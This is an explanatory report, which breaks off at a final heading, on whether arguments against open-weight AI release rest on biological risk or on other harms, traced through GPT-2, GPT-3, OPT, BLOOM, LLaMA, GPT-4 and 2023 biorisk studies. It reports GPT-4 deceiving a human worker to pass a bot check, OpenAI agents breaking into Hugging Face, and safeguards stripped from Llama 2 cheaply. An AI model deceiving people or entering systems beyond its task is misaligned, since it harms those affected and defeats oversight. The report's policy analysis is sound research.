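# How much the case against open-weight AI release rests on biological risk, compared with other harms

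## What are open weights, and which harms are cited against releasing them?

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, though not always their most capable ones. Since 2019, some developers, governments and researchers have argued that certain models should not be released this way, or not yet. The harms they cite have changed over time and include disinformation, spam, sexual imagery of real people and of children, cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, and biological weapons, which became the leading reason after 2023. Judging how much of the case rests on biology requires knowing who cited each harm, on what evidence and with what consequence.

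### Weights and access

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own computers, and users send requests through a website, an app or an API (a channel that lets other software send requests and get answers). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access. Users could reach Midjourney's image generator only through the company's own application. Anthropic's Claude 4 also took requests from outside software, and OpenAI let customers adapt GPT-5 by further training on OpenAI's machines.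 Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 were open-weight, meaning anyone could download the file. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, free of restrictions on use. Most models that people call "open source" lack these, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

With the file, a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and a university can study the model's inner workings. CBS News reported in October 2026 that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, had used open-weight models to investigate a break-in on its servers because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

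Open models also trail closed ones by less than a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, or by several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If a closed model has a dangerous ability, an open model with the same ability will therefore probably be available for download soon, unless someone decides not to release it.

### Why release differs from access

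Three features of open weights matter to every argument against releasing them.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by comparing two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

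The developer also can't see how people use the copies they download. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News explains that Anthropic could detect this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees, and that it banned the accounts. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no activity to examine and no accounts to ban.

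Users can also remove the safeguards. Some are filters around the model, which anyone running it themselves can leave out. Others are refusal behaviors that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. A team at the US research institute RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap, according to the team's lead researcher, Steph Guerra, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

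Closed models differ from open ones in degree. Guerra points out that closed models can be tampered with too, and users do get past their refusals. Running the largest open models also takes expensive hardware, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. They add, however, that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

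All three features apply outside biology too. They hold equally for a model that helps a forger and one that helps a bomb-maker, so they explain why release matters but not which harm should determine whether to release a model.

### The six harm categories

The harms in the debate fall into six categories. The examples below are illustrations, not cases.

| Harm category | What it covers | Example |
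|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Help with obtaining, making or spreading a pathogen or toxin | A person with no laboratory training gets expert guidance towards producing a dangerous virus |
| Cyber offence | Finding or exploiting software weaknesses, writing malware, attacking computer systems | A criminal group uses a model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software |
| Loss of control | A model acting outside human direction | A model working on a task by itself breaks into computers that nobody told it to touch |
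| Disinformation | Producing false or manipulative content at scale | Hundreds of fake accounts post generated news stories before a local election |
| Abuse imagery | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery | A man turns photographs of a former partner into sexual images and posts them |
| Fraud or harassment | Deceiving people for gain, or targeting them with abuse | A caller with a cloned voice poses as a grandson who needs money |

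The kinds of evidence for these harms differ considerably. Bengio and colleagues describe scams and intimate imagery as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common they are. They report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyber operations, and that manipulation with AI occurs but is not yet widespread. For biology, the evidence is mostly that several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices, so the developers added safeguards to those models in 2025.

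Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the ability to cause this. Under the looser definition in the table, it has happened, because OpenAI's own agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights make such events more likely, so they left loss of control out of their list of risks.

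Some harms fit more than one category. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, could be fraud or cyber offence. This report counts it as fraud unless the document citing it treats it as a step in an attack on a computer system.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model over what they could do with other available tools. A model can therefore give accurate information about a dangerous subject without providing uplift, as when it describes a pathogen in terms any reader could find in an encyclopedia. Uplift also depends on the person, since a beginner may learn something from a page that is useless to a virologist.

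Biology shows how hard uplift is to measure. Guerra describes information from a model as one small step in a long process, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers cannot ethically carry out the whole process to see how much a model helps, so they test parts of it and then have to argue about what the results imply for the whole.

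Marginal risk is the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this comparison central to the debate and set out a six-step test for it. Roughly, let H₁ be the harm one expects if the developer publishes the weights and H₀ the harm one expects if it does not. Then

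marginal risk = H₁ − H₀.

A harm can be large even if releasing a model would barely increase it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of crime costs a country $100 million a year without a release and $101 million with it, while another costs $1 million without and $10 million with it. The first crime is by far the bigger problem, but the second is a better argument against releasing the model because the release adds $9 million to its annual cost, compared with $1 million for the first.

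Kapoor and colleagues argue that a serious harm need not carry a large marginal risk. Their example is spear phishing, in which the sender tailors a fraudulent message to one victim. Filters in email services and operating systems catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so releasing a model's weights adds little risk. The paper sees a larger marginal risk in sexual images of specific people. Users can adapt an open image model to make these, and once an adapted version circulates, it takes far less skill to use than older photo-editing software.

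Even the phishing example is open to dispute. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that examined open weights for the president in 2024, thought that helping with phishing and similar deception might be open models' most significant near-term cyber risk. Both judgements can be true, since the largest of several small added risks is still small, but they leave very different impressions.

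How much risk an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater for future models than for those already released. The last condition is sensible because restricting a new model does not reduce the risk from an equally dangerous one that people have already downloaded. But it also means that every release raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looked acceptable at the time.

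The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for openness. Developers have applied that measure selectively. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two of the six categories, and compared them with existing open and closed models (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, August 2025). A study designed this way can find a marginal risk in biology or cyber offence, but it does not measure the risk from fraud or abuse imagery, however large that might be.

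### Why counting harms is difficult

The simplest way to measure how much of the case rests on biological risk, counting how often each harm appears, is flawed in several ways.

Many documents mention biology only as part of CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The US executive order of October 2023 used the term when it defined a "dual-use foundation model", a large general model that could pose serious security risks. A reader may take a CBRN warning as evidence about all four kinds of weapon when the supporting material concerns only one or two. NTIA's CBRN section, for example, is mostly about biology, with some chemistry and almost nothing specific on radiological or nuclear weapons, and it ends with a request that future work treat the four separately. A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake and count every mention of CBRN as an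 argument about biology. In this report, a bare "CBRN" counts as naming biological weapons, because the term includes them, but only material specifically about biology counts as evidence of biological risk.

"Dual-use" is even vaguer, because it covers both biology and cyber offence. Tse and colleagues report that the developer Z.AI cited dual-use risks when it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, with vetted security partners testing it first and the full weights coming out last. This is an actual delay of an open-weight release, though the account is the company's own, since Z.AI staff helped write the framework. The choice of security partners suggests that cyber offence was the concern, but Z.AI did not give that as its reason.

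A harm's position in a list is weak evidence of how serious the writers thought it was. The executive order's definition puts CBRN weapons first, while Bengio and colleagues put biological and chemical risks last of four kinds of malicious use, after criminal content, manipulation and cyberattacks. We shouldn't infer that the order's drafters thought biology the gravest danger, or that Bengio and colleagues thought it the least grave, unless they said so. The number of headings is also weak evidence. Kapoor and colleagues survey seven kinds of misuse, but two are forms of fraud and two are forms of abuse imagery, so another writer could have listed five.

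### A four-level scale

What matters more than the number of mentions is what a harm does in a document. The scale used throughout has four levels:

1. Named: the document mentions the harm as a reason for concern about open weights.
2. Assessed: the document gives evidence about the harm, such as test results, incident figures or a study.
3. Blocking: under a rule in the document, the harm can stop or delay a release.
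4. Decisive: a developer or government gave the harm as its reason for an actual decision to withhold, delay or restrict weights.

Each harm gets the highest level it reaches, and it can reach a higher level without meeting a lower one. For example, loss of control counts as blocking in Tse and colleagues' framework, which suspends a release when a model crosses certain "red lines", including loss of control, even though they decline to analyse that harm.

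An invented case shows how the scale works. Suppose a company called Larch publishes a release policy for its next open-weight model.

| Harm category | What Larch's policy contains | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | First place in the opening list of concerns, and nothing more | 1 |
| Fraud or harassment | A mention in the same list | 1 |
| Abuse imagery | A page of figures from a child-protection hotline, but no rule about release | 2 |
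| Biological weapons | "CBRN" in the opening list, results of biology tests, and a score above which Larch will not release | 3 |
| Cyber offence | Test results, a similar limit, and a statement that Larch held back its previous model for ten weeks because it was too good at finding software flaws | 4 |
| Loss of control | Nothing | None |

Disinformation appears to be Larch's main concern in the opening list, but the rules treat biology and cyber offence equally. Cyber offence ranks highest on the scale because it is the only harm over which a model has actually been withheld. The chemical, radiological and nuclear parts of "CBRN" are only named, since Larch tested only for biology.

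The levels measure the part a harm plays in an argument, not how severe or likely the harm is. Level 4 also depends on what the decision-maker chose to say in public, and a company that cites safety may also have had commercial reasons. The coding is this reference's own reading of documents chosen because they shaped the debate. Because these documents are not a statistical sample, a tally of their levels would not measure opinion in the field as a whole.

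## What reasons did developers give for withholding language models before 2023?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and declined to publish its weights. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly the model could continue an opening sentence for about a page. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but about half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company withheld the model out of concern about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four ways people might misuse the model: to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

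That puts disinformation and fraud or harassment at level 4 (decisive) from the start. None of the four misuses involves biology. OpenAI mentioned biotechnology only as a field that, like cybersecurity, has long debated what is safe to publish.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In February it had not planned these stages and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review pointed out. Each stage was meant to give people time to study one model before a stronger one came out. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with outside research groups.

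OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May largely because it believed that many other groups could already train something similar. This was an argument about marginal risk, although OpenAI didn't use that term. It thought this version was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full model.

By August 2019, researchers at Cornell University had tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. A person had picked out some of the samples, and in one group 72% of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Software for detecting GPT-2's text was right about 90% to 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. Most posts are genuine, so a filter that wrongly flagged even 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. OpenAI said the credibility findings made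 it more cautious about releasing language models. It still released the 774-million version, and planned to publish the full model within a few months unless it changed its mind because of a partner's findings or misuse of the new version.

In November 2019, OpenAI reported that people gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could misuse GPT-2 by training it further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model, only some discussion of spam and phishing.

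This evidence was weaker than it looks. OpenAI stressed that the full model scored 0.19 points higher on credibility than the 774-million-parameter version, which had been public for three months and had become the baseline. The full model's gain over the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. OpenAI also could not easily detect misuse of downloaded copies, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its long report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), mentions biology in connection with medical research and the sharing of genetic data, but never as a misuse.

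### The dispute over GPT-2

Some researchers called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a sensible precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but objected to how it did so, warning that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was also undecided. He set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) because he thought it had received little careful attention.

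In the magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that OpenAI should release the weights. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, addressed a comparison with Photoshop, which had also made it possible to fake media. It countered that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

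OpenAI had conceded part of the critics' case before they made it. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the model. It argued that withholding the weights would at first limit how many organisations had such a system and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

GPT-2 was easy to reproduce, as critics would expect, but other developers were also willing to hold back, at least for a while. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet nobody had published one of GPT-2's full size, and teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged release. By November, some developers had published larger models, so the delay can have done little to protect people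 by then. OpenAI said it was completing its stages mainly to give the field a full test case.

### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. It withheld the weights and let outside users reach the model only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights anyway. Finally, the company could respond to misuse through an API, whereas it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful applications.

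Only the last of these reasons concerns harm, and only in general terms, since OpenAI said it could not predict what people would do with its models. It was more specific about the uses for which it would cut off customers. These included harassment, deliberate deception, radicalization, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support for a cause), but not biology.

OpenAI had little evidence for these harms and said so. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays and abuse of legal processes as possible misuses, and its section on misuse did not mention biology. OpenAI's researchers had monitored forums where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They found much discussion of misuse after GPT-2's release, but few experiments since then and no successful deployments.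 Threat analysts they consulted had seen no discernible change in the operations of state-sponsored groups.

OpenAI restricted GPT-3 more than GPT-2, even though it had found little misuse of GPT-2. That is defensible, since GPT-3 was much more capable and people found its news articles hard to tell from human writing. But OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons, so concern about misuse cannot fully explain the decision. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another general language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. That January, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing, as Fortune (2025) reported.

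OpenAI's later accounts of the danger from GPT-2 also used different examples from the original list, so a single account can be an unreliable guide to which harm mattered. OpenAI cited disinformation when it explained its API in 2020, and phishing emails when it told the same story to the NTIA (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI's worries were typical of the period. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey led by researchers at DeepMind, grouped malicious uses under disinformation, fraud, surveillance and censorship, and help with writing code, whether for cyberattacks or for weapons.

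### OPT-175B and BLOOM

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described a family of language models built to match GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta published the weights of nearly all of them, up to 66 billion parameters, but offered the largest, OPT-175B, only on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta AI later explained that applicants with earlier publications were among those it prioritized.

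Zhang and colleagues at Meta argued mainly that closed access had hindered work on bias and toxicity (hateful or abusive output), and that the research community could agree on what counts as harm only if it had models to study. They tested their own model, OPT-175B, for both problems. On a benchmark of nine kinds of stereotype, where a higher score means more bias, OPT-175B scored 69.5 overall and GPT-3 scored 67.2. OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. The team thought this might be partly because its training data included so much unmoderated social media.

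It is less clear what the restrictions were supposed to prevent. Meta AI said it chose a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", without naming a kind of misuse. The OPT paper called the technology "premature for commercial deployment", as quoted in BINUS University's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022). *Decoding Large-Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, interprets bias and harmful uses as the reasons for giving OPT to researchers first. It also finds that bias and toxicity are the release risks mentioned most prominently in the papers it covers. Neither fits the six categories used here, because a model can produce stereotypes without anyone misusing it. Counting only deliberate misuse therefore misses much of what developers were measuring in these years. Neither Meta's stated reasons nor its tests of bias and toxicity involved biology.

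Two months later, BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, took the opposite approach to access. It let anyone download the 176 billion parameters of its model, BLOOM, but the licence listed 13 forbidden uses. Users could not use the model to break the law, harm minors, spread verifiably false information in order to hurt others, expose personal data, harass or impersonate people, or pass off its text as human. Other clauses forbade discrimination, fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and predictions that a person will commit a crime. The clause closest to biology banned medical advice. No clause named biological weapons, though making one would fall under the general ban on breaking the law.

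A licence of this kind gives the developer grounds for a complaint against someone who breaks it but doesn't prevent the breach. BigScience decided, in effect, that the harms it had listed justified conditions on use but not a limit on who could have the weights.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced its next model, LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, again citing the need to prevent misuse. In its paper, Meta measured the model's bias, toxicity and tendency to repeat common falsehoods. Within days of the announcement, someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

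On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their U.S. Senate letter (2023) opens with spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment, then turns to phishing, cybercrime, self-harm, antisemitism and obscene material involving children. It also cites Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had used to make sexual images of real women. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

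The senators' best evidence was that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but not that it gave a fraudster much help, since most people can write such a note themselves. The senators had little other evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. They cited people using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on it that gave false and troubling answers before its makers took it down. For malware and fraud, they relied on reports about ChatGPT, a closed model.

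In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that openness helps researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating the field, and they did not call for a ban on open weights. They complained that Meta seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment even though a leak was foreseeable, and they asked whether the company had any rules for when to keep a model private. Seven weeks later, their subcommittee heard testimony about AI and biological weapons.

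### GPT-4

By then, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for that danger. It released the model in March 2023 through ChatGPT and its API, along with a technical report and a system card, which describes a model's risks and the developer's response to them. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model before its release.

Some testers examined whether GPT-4 could help someone develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the GPT-4 system card, an early version could find public information that is hard to locate and explain it to people without scientific training, which would shorten their research. It could also comment on a user's plans for obtaining materials. But its answers were often too vague or impractical to use, and the longer ones tended to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough to produce such a weapon.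 In a separate chemistry test, an expert connected the model to tools for searching the literature, planning a synthesis and checking suppliers. The system found alternatives to a known compound that a person could buy. The expert used a leukaemia drug for the demonstration, but someone could use the same steps to find a substitute for a controlled substance.

OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. Early versions could not do so effectively. In one exercise, GPT-4, working with a researcher, told a human worker that it had poor eyesight and got the worker to solve a test meant to block bots. The Center did not have the final model and did not train the model it had for specific tasks, so its tests may have missed some of what GPT-4 could do.

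These tests make GPT-4 the turning point only in what OpenAI assessed. The system card still covers the older concerns of disinformation, harassment, bias and cyberattacks, and OpenAI didn't cite biology when it explained its secrecy about the model. It withheld even the model's size, training data and computing power, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It didn't specify which harms it had in mind or how much safety mattered compared with competition. Biological risk thus entered the record through tests of a closed model, and the results were mostly reassuring. A year later OpenAI told the NTIA that it evaluated its models for risks in cybersecurity, autonomous operation, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with no separate category for the spam and phishing that had worried it in 2019.

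### The decisions on the four-level scale

Three of the codings are debatable. GPT-3 gets a 4 for disinformation and for fraud or harassment because OpenAI's examples of misuse fall into those categories, although OpenAI gave a more general reason. GPT-3 gets a 2 for cyber offence because the researchers looked for signs of misuse among people who spread malware. BLOOM's forbidden uses are coded only as "named" because they restricted what people could do with the weights, not who could get them. The table includes the senators' letter for comparison and gives bias and toxicity their own column, although they are outside the six harm categories. A dash means that the harm was not among the stated reasons, listed misuses or tests.

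| Decision | Disinfor­mation | Fraud or harassment | Cyber offence | Abuse imagery | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Bias and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release (2019) | 4 | 4 | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| GPT-3, API only (2020) | 4 | 4 | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| OPT-175B, access by request (2022) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| BLOOM, licence conditions (2022) | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 |
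| LLaMA, access by request (2023) | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| GPT-4, closed (2023) | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Senators' letter on LLaMA (2023) | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 1 |

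## What put biology first in 2023, and has the evidence held up?

On 25 July 2023, seven weeks after their letter to Meta, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley led a hearing on AI. Reuters reported that senators of both parties were alarmed that someone might use AI to create a biological attack (*US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*). Four documents from June to October 2023 made the case for this concern: a report on a classroom exercise, a conceptual paper, testimony at the hearing and an experiment on a modified open-weight model. Only the experiment was mainly about open weights.

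### An hour in an MIT classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a course exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked students without a scientific background to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. There were three groups, and each group of three or four had one computer and an hour to use GPT-4, Google's Bard and several other chatbots, including open-source ones. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, explained in general terms how laboratories make viruses, and suggested what a person without laboratory skills might do instead. They seldom refused, and the students easily got past most refusals.

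The team concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified some. The exercise cannot support so strong a claim. No group attempted the task without a chatbot, so nobody knows how much of the material the students would have found with a search engine. The students could also search the web on their own devices during the hour, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. They did no laboratory work. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and based their paper on what each group reported at the end. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a novice to a reliable way of causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one.

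Their remedies had little to do with open weights. They wanted outside experts to test any model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it, companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data. They estimated that these papers made up less than 1% of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They expected open-source developers to adopt safeguards too, because a single disaster would bring extremely harsh regulation.

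### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

In the same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished two dangers that people often confused. A language model can explain existing knowledge to people who lack it, so it may lower the barriers to misuse. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, and proposes new proteins or other biological agents. It is most useful to people who already have skills, and it may increase the maximum harm they can do.

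Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, gave historical examples of weapons programmes that failed partly because their scientists misunderstood something or could not get a procedure to work. A patient tutor might have helped them. But he noted that the MIT exercise had no comparison group, and he called the risks he described "still largely speculative". The examples also show that a group can fail even with a trained virologist and the relevant protocols.

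The distinction matters for open weights because, as Sandbrink pointed out, universities and companies were already publishing many design tools openly. Withholding a language model's weights would not restrict access to those tools. He asked developers and policymakers to gather evidence on when the risk of publishing model weights outweighed the benefits, but did not propose a general rule.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, that agents built on language models can carry out the first steps of using specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most biological design tools are open-source and have no guardrails. If agents become good at operating these tools, an open language model's ability to run them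 could matter more than its own knowledge of biology.

### Amodei's testimony

At the July hearing, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sorted AI's risks by when he expected them. He said bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present or about to be. He placed large-scale misuse of science, "especially biology", in the medium term, two to three years away, and systems that humans might fail to control in the long term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quoted him as saying he concentrated on the medium-term risks because they had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

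His evidence came from a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. According to Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, they asked whether current models could supply the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, the ones that people cannot find through Google or in textbooks. This was a better question than the MIT class's, because it excluded what a search engine would have turned up. The models could supply some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models without proper safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces.

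Anthropic did not publish the study. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said the officials and researchers he had already briefed found the results disquieting. There may be good reasons to keep such findings secret, but outsiders could not check which steps the models supplied, who judged the answers, or how heavily the extrapolation relied on assumptions.

Amodei mentioned open models in part of one sentence, which said that bad actors might build their own AI, steal it, or repurpose open-source models "if powerful enough open-source models become available". He also wanted the United States to guard against the "uncontrolled release" of trained systems, but his main proposal was compulsory testing of all new and more powerful models, including closed ones.

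### A modified Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with safeguards, and within two days other people had published versions of a smaller Llama 2 model without them. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, tested what this might mean for biological risk. They gave 17 people two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. The "Spicy" version had been trained further by its developers to answer anything, and then by the team on virology papers. The participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The team chose this virus because most people today have some immunity to related strains,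 so it probably wouldn't spread.

Participants had to pretend they intended harm and make that intent obvious. The team reasoned that a model with weak safeguards would refuse blatant requests much as a future model with excellent safeguards would refuse subtle ones. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. Base almost always refused those eleven, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found Spicy much more useful. Nobody obtained everything needed, though one participant came very close.

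The experiment showed convincingly that safeguards can be removed cheaply. Training a model of Llama 2's size cost millions of dollars, but removing its refusals cost about $200. The extra training on virology cost another $20 and made no appreciable difference to accuracy.

The experiment showed much less about uplift. It had no group that used only the internet, so the gap between Base and Spicy measures how much the refusals held back, not the marginal risk. If Spicy had been exactly as helpful as a search engine, the added risk would have been zero, but the experiment could have produced the same gap. Gopal and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker to find and easier to understand. Participants also lost considerable time to facts and references that the model invented.

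The team's main conclusion was that future models would be more capable and more accurate, so releasing their weights would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well developers had safeguarded the models. The team proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold of deaths or damage. These developers should also have to carry insurance, which would cost less for a model with no biological ability.

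On the four-level scale biology gets no higher than 2 (assessed) in any of the four 2023 documents.

### The critics and the replies

The missing comparison group became the critics' main objection. The essay *Propaganda or Science?* checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that had called for a ban on powerful open-source models, and found good evidence in none of them. Anthropic's statements were the best of these sources, but they relied on data that nobody outside the company could see. The other citations traced back to a single experiment without a control group.

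The Llama 2 paper said that Spicy could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread headed *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, a critic objected that anyone who can do that is already something of an expert. A co-author replied that the central claim was about future models, and that it was uncertain how Llama 2 compared with Google. This answers the charge that the paper overstated what Llama 2 could do, but it also means that the paper's case for restriction depended on a forecast.

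Some readers thought both sides had overstated their case. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Propaganda or Science?*, agreed that current models seemed to offer a terrorist little help and that the papers lacked the necessary controls, but thought the essay understated the case for risk. The papers' lack of controls doesn't show that the models are safe.

A second objection is that information was never the main barrier, since much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained that headlines about chatbots made sophisticated biological weapons seem within any malicious person's reach. Sandbrink had already answered part of this objection by distinguishing between kinds of tacit knowledge. AI would probably do little for the muscle memory of handling a pipette,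 but it might well help with the undocumented adjustments that make a protocol work, or with combining knowledge from several specialties.

Other defenders argue that even a small added chance of a pandemic would mean many deaths on average. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons, and guesses that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. It puts the added yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed about 30 million people, at somewhat more than 0.1%. But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a chance of about 0.33%, or deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are. It also applies only once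 models can give amateurs that much help, and whether they can is in dispute.

### Who paid for the research

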